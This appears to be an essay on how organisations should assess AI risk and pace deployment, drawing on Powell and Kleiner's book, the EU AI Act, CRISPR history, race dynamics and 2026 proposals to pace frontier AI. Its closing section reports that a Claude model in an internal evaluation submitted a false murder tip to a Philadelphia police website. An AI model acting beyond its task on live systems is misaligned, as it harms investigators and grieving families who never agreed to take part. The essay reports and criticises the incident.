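Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how expensive each would be. Repeating the exercise would gradually turn unimagined events into imagined ones. The United States already does something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants the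 federal government to do the same for the most severe AI risks.

Powell's advice to imagine the worst with the people affected is a small version of the same idea. A benefits office that asked single parents what they would do if their payments stopped might hear about evictions and high-interest loans, which no accuracy test of the software would reveal. Some harms would still come as a surprise, so the office would also need to monitor the system after launch and be able to switch it off.

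In the book's foreword, the technology investor Esther Dyson proposes that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurance companies, should price the risk. The estimate would then come from an outsider with its own money at stake. A deployer with a dangerous system would pay more for cover, which would give it a reason to make the system safer. Reinsurers also have experience of disasters that hit many policyholders at once, as a fault in a widely used AI model might.

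Liability insurance premiums are an incomplete measure of harm because insurers pay only for successful claims. A family that cannot afford a lawyer adds little to the premium, however much it has lost. Premiums would therefore not reflect the harm to many of the same people that an analysis based on reputation misses.

Insurers may also decline to offer a price. The University of Edinburgh's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a set of lecture slides, reproduces an exclusion for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. Being refused cover is some warning, but this exclusion applies equally to a spam filter and a fraud screen, so a deployer can't use it to identify which of its systems are dangerous.

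### Harvard's framework and the EU AI Act

The framework most similar to Powell and Kleiner's method comes from Harvard. In *AI for the People*, Fagan, Gong and Ulmer (2026) recommend "thinking slow" about AI, meaning a deliberate, analytical assessment that draws on research. Their framework has four steps, starting with a list of the risks and ending with their inclusion in the cost-benefit analysis. Fagan has since applied it to an imaginary chatbot that decides who qualifies for a housing subsidy, in the recorded lecture *Harvard Lecturer Mark Fagan on Identifying AI Risks for Organizations* (Harvard Magazine, 2026).

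Both methods make risk to people part of a larger calculation, so the objection about people who gain nothing applies to both. The calculations serve different purposes, though. Powell advises a company to add the result to its own risk-benefit analysis, where harm to outsiders may count only if it also hurts the company. Fagan writes mainly for public agencies, which exist to serve the people they might hurt. An agency therefore has less excuse for leaving that harm out, although the Dutch tax authority did so.

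The EU's AI Act goes further than either because it makes assessment a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that build these systems, must manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

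Certain deployers, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, have a separate duty to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Before they first use a system, they must describe whom it will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. The screen in the example would most likely fall under both duties, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits.

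The Act gives separate tasks to the builder and the deployer, so neither can assume that the other is doing the assessment. It does not provide for offsetting harm to people against a company's profit, though the word "acceptable" leaves plenty of room for judgement. It bans a few practices, including some forms of social scoring, whatever their benefits.

Organisations can still treat legal duties as paperwork. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management is becoming a set of technical routines that suit large companies and their experts but do too little to reduce harm.

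Neither of the Act's assessment duties applies yet. According to the *National Law Review*, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Meanwhile, a European benefits office must still assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

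## Does the principle mean deploying more slowly?

Until the EU's high-risk rules apply, most deployers decide for themselves how soon to release a system. Powell and Kleiner want them to take longer when the system could hurt people, but not to give up the technology. Powell told CXOTalk that she would be very hesitant to advise any company to go "full steam ahead". Kleiner told Imaginize World that AI "is not going to be postponed, let alone eliminated", because people already depend on it.

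She recommended a "skunkworks", a small unit outside the core business where staff can test ideas in a controlled way. Promising products could then move to larger tests, but she would not merge them all into one company-wide process. She would still automate simple, repetitive tasks. She also said that systems which deal only with other automated systems need a "very different calculus" from products that affect people. The right speed therefore depends on who could be hurt. A company might take a week to deploy software that reorders office supplies, but spend months testing software that screens job applicants.

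Deploying slowly also delays the benefits of AI. Powell's slides cite a September 2023 study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which those using AI worked 25 per cent faster and produced results of 40 per cent higher quality. But on a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. A firm that gave the tool to everybody at once would get both effects, and might not notice the errors for some time.

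### The illusion of control

Powell and Kleiner argue for slowing down mainly because people feel in control of automated systems when they are not. According to SupplyChainBrain, they call this an "illusion of control". Powell's example is Amazon's buy button. It saves time, but she asked how many people use it to buy things they don't need or can't afford. She told CXOTalk that real control requires a cost-benefit analysis, which nobody carries out for every small decision. Instead, she said, "we delegate our controls to our systems".

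Kleiner credits a similar idea to Sheena Iyengar, a management professor at Columbia whom he and Powell interviewed: "If it's easy, it's probably not real control." Someone who clicks a button does not know what else the click triggers. In Kleiner's view, that person can either give up control or watch closely what happens.

The same illusion can affect an organisation. A manager who approves 200 automated decisions in an hour spends 18 seconds on each. The manager is officially in charge but has no time to check whether any of the decisions is wrong.

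Taking longer doesn't guarantee control, however. The Dutch tax officials checked high-scoring benefit claims by hand, which was slow, but could not see why the model had picked them. Control can also be effective when it is easy, as with an emergency stop button, which works because engineers did the difficult part beforehand. Extra time helps only if people use it to learn something that could change the decision and have the power to change it.

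### The CRISPR comparison

Powell contrasts AI with CRISPR, the gene-editing tool that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier developed. She told CXOTalk that Doudna announced in a talk that the scientists were not releasing CRISPR yet, because the world first had to discuss whether it wanted "designer babies". Powell said there was never such a debate about AI.

In fact, Doudna and Charpentier had published the method in 2012, and laboratories around the world were using it by the time Doudna gave the talk in 2015. Berrett-Koehler's chapter is more accurate and says that Doudna called for a "global conversation" and joined other scientists in advocating a pause in research until there was acceptable oversight. That is still a little broad, because in 2015 Doudna and her colleagues strongly discouraged using edited embryos to produce babies but supported laboratory research.

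Powell and Kleiner count 30 countries that ban or severely restrict research on changes to human genes that children would inherit. They admit that "no agreement has completely halted a technology". In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other uses of CRISPR went ahead, and in late 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment based on it for sickle cell disease.

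The real history of CRISPR fits the first principle better than Powell's version does. Scientists tried to hold back one dangerous use while patients benefited from others, which is close to the book's two goals. But CRISPR was easier to restrain than AI. Producing an edited baby requires a fertility clinic, which a government can license and inspect, and no large industry was racing to produce one. Kleiner told Imaginize World that AI is "cheap, easy to use, and in many ways accessible".

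In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. "We didn't pause, we accelerated," Powell said. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same month as the letter.

Powell was too optimistic about what governments did next. She told CXOTalk that more than 20 countries had signed a promise at Bletchley Park in November 2023 not to deploy AI that could destroy the world. The Bletchley Declaration contains no such promise. Its signatories recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to work together to understand the risks.

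### Why companies choose speed

Casey Cerretani, the systems engineer, described a "gung-ho race to get the technology in place" at most companies. He said that only three firms provide cloud computing worldwide, and that perhaps two would win. If he is right, a firm that falls behind could lose its place in the market. Powell and Kleiner write that companies avoid serious conversations about harm because these would slow the rush. Some also become more secretive so that their leaders don't have to deal with the conflict.

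Software engineers' habits also encourage speed. Kleiner told Imaginize World that engineers do not expect new code to be free of bugs, so they release it and learn from how people use it. He calls this part of the joy of software, until unintended consequences start to affect people. He said software engineers have no equivalent of the Hippocratic oath and no certification like that of bridge engineers.

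Powell studied whether companies could restrain themselves in her Columbia thesis, "The Limits and Possibilities in the Self-Regulation of Artificial Intelligence". She tested her hypothesis on engineers she knew in companies, nonprofits and governments. Kleiner summed up the result by saying, "The short answer was no." The long answer, he added, was that companies have to regulate themselves in some ways anyway.

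Powell says the pressure builds as a company grows. A start-up has to please its investors, then perhaps the stock market, while staying ahead of its competitors, and each stage brings new compromises. She prefers slower growth but says American business rarely embraces it. She told CXOTalk that the biggest technology companies "literally cannot" regulate themselves.

Even so, one of Powell's slides is titled "The Apex Benchmark: A Model of Self-Regulation". It has no accompanying explanation, so it is unclear what a company must do to meet the benchmark. The slide that asks what clients would refuse to do for money also mentions self-regulation. Powell evidently still wants companies to set their own limits, although her research gives little reason to rely on those limits.

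Cornell Policy Review's *The Perils of Self-Regulation* supports her conclusion. It argues that market pressure often discourages restraint even when companies recognise a possible harm, and that voluntary ethics programmes work mostly as "reputational insurance".

### ChatGPT and Bard

Powell's best example of companies weighing risk differently is the launch of two chatbots. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, she told CXOTalk, most people had never heard of the company. It had money from Microsoft and little reputation to lose, so going first made sense. By her account, ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months.

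Google had long worked on similar technology, but Powell said that the risk was much greater for Google because billions of people already used and trusted its products. Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public gradually, which she called "much more responsible". She also said that Google "flubbed" the launch because it wasn't ready. An advertisement for Bard included a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

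A year later, Google had renamed Bard to Gemini and paused its generation of pictures of people, after it produced historically inaccurate ones. Powell saw this as Google taking responsibility and losing users and investors as a result.

Both companies were intentional about risk in that they thought about it before acting. But in Powell's telling, they mainly weighed risks to their own market share, reputation and customers' trust. Google was more cautious because it had more to lose, so its users' safety depended partly on the size of its business, even though a false answer about a medicine is equally dangerous whichever chatbot gives it.

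Google's caution also had limits. The company announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, and the main change in that time was the competition. Powell thinks Bard was not ready when Google announced it.

### When rivals do not wait

A simple example shows why competitive pressure is hard to resist. Suppose two companies with similar systems face the same choice between releasing now and waiting three months for more safety testing. The invented figures below are one company's profits in millions of euros.

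| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 6 | 1 |
| Company releases now | 9 | 4 |

The company earns €3 million more by releasing now, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and earn €4 million each, although they would have earned €6 million each if both had waited. Assessing the risk does not change this outcome unless it changes the figures.

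If the company also counted €4 million of harm to outsiders as a cost of early release, it would wait even if its rival did not. An intentional company can therefore hold back, but only if it gives real weight to the harm to other people. If it waited alone, it would earn €1 million and its rival €9 million, and the rival's system would still hurt people.

Real markets are not always so harsh. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held back its first Claude in 2022, partly to avoid starting a race. The delay did not slow OpenAI, which released ChatGPT a few months later, but it did not ruin Anthropic either. By September 2026, Dave Karpf was describing Anthropic as the company "currently winning that AI race", in a piece arguing that Anthropic's chief executive should not set the pace (Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

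Powell and Kleiner have three replies to the problem of rivals: regulation, outside auditors and creative friction. In the example, a €4 million fine for skipping the tests would make waiting the better choice for both companies, so neither would lose customers by waiting. A company's good intentions can't ensure this, because its rival may not wait. But Kleiner calls regulation a dilemma in itself, because he finds neither quick, forceful rules nor a hands-off approach fully acceptable. He also points out that governments cannot pay technical experts as much as industry can.

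Auditors would check whether companies had done what they promised. Kleiner expected the EU to require audits of high-risk systems, much as public companies must have financial audits, and said auditors were already entering some firms "against their will". The final EU AI Act is weaker because it lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

Creative friction slows decisions inside a company. Kleiner told SupplyChainBrain, "Friction is what prevents the smoothness from running away from us." During the CXOTalk interview, he asked by Twitter how an organisation could credibly show that it was taking risk into account. Powell recommended decision-makers from varied backgrounds, who take longer because somebody is always asking whether the others have thought of something. She admitted that involving affected communities as well takes more time and energy, and often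 more money.

Such questioning can reveal a fault that would have been expensive for the company. But when the harm falls only on outsiders, friction slows the company without slowing its rivals. Friction is also not a very good answer to Kleiner's question, because outsiders cannot see whether anyone listened to the objections.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for outside help with the AI race. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building new ones.

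In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an argument for slowing down that is similar to the twin goals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that failing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits, but "building it too fast is reckless". He called for capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists this waiting period under the heading "A Speed Limit to Prevent Full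 RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

The wait would apply to a company's use of its own model, possibly before any customer had access to it. Powell and Kleiner's definition refers to places "where the technology is deployed", which makes it easy to overlook such internal use. Amodei's proposal also addresses the problem in the table, at least within the United States, because every leading laboratory would have to wait.

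The plan would not bind companies in China. Partly for this reason, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it does not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

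David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects from the other side. In September he told the laboratories to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability should restrain them, rather than an approval system (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). In October he warned that a safety bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. The draft applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks then called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit.

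The charge is plausible. A large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also distrusts Amodei's power, but sees that power as a reason to ask whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Powell had already told CXOTalk in 2024 that big technology companies ask Congress for regulation and then offer to teach it how to regulate.

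But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still protect people. Setting the threshold high enough to exempt start-ups would answer much of Sacks's complaint without removing the safety tests. His own proposals also have weaknesses, since a voluntary slowdown leaves each company with the incentives in the table and liability applies only after someone has been hurt.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Rules about release dates can miss harm that happens during testing. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

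CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

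The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. If detectives had believed the tip, they could have wasted time on it or given a family false hope.

Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since October 2025, but nobody had decided to deploy it as a source of information for the police. It reached them through an exercise Anthropic was running for its own purposes. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe was also on a test, with far worse consequences. In both cases, the people at risk had not agreed to take part.

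Powell's advice to begin with small experiments therefore needs the condition that the experiments be contained. A trial with one model and a handful of tasks can still affect strangers if it has access to public roads or live websites. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a precaution it could have taken before the first test.
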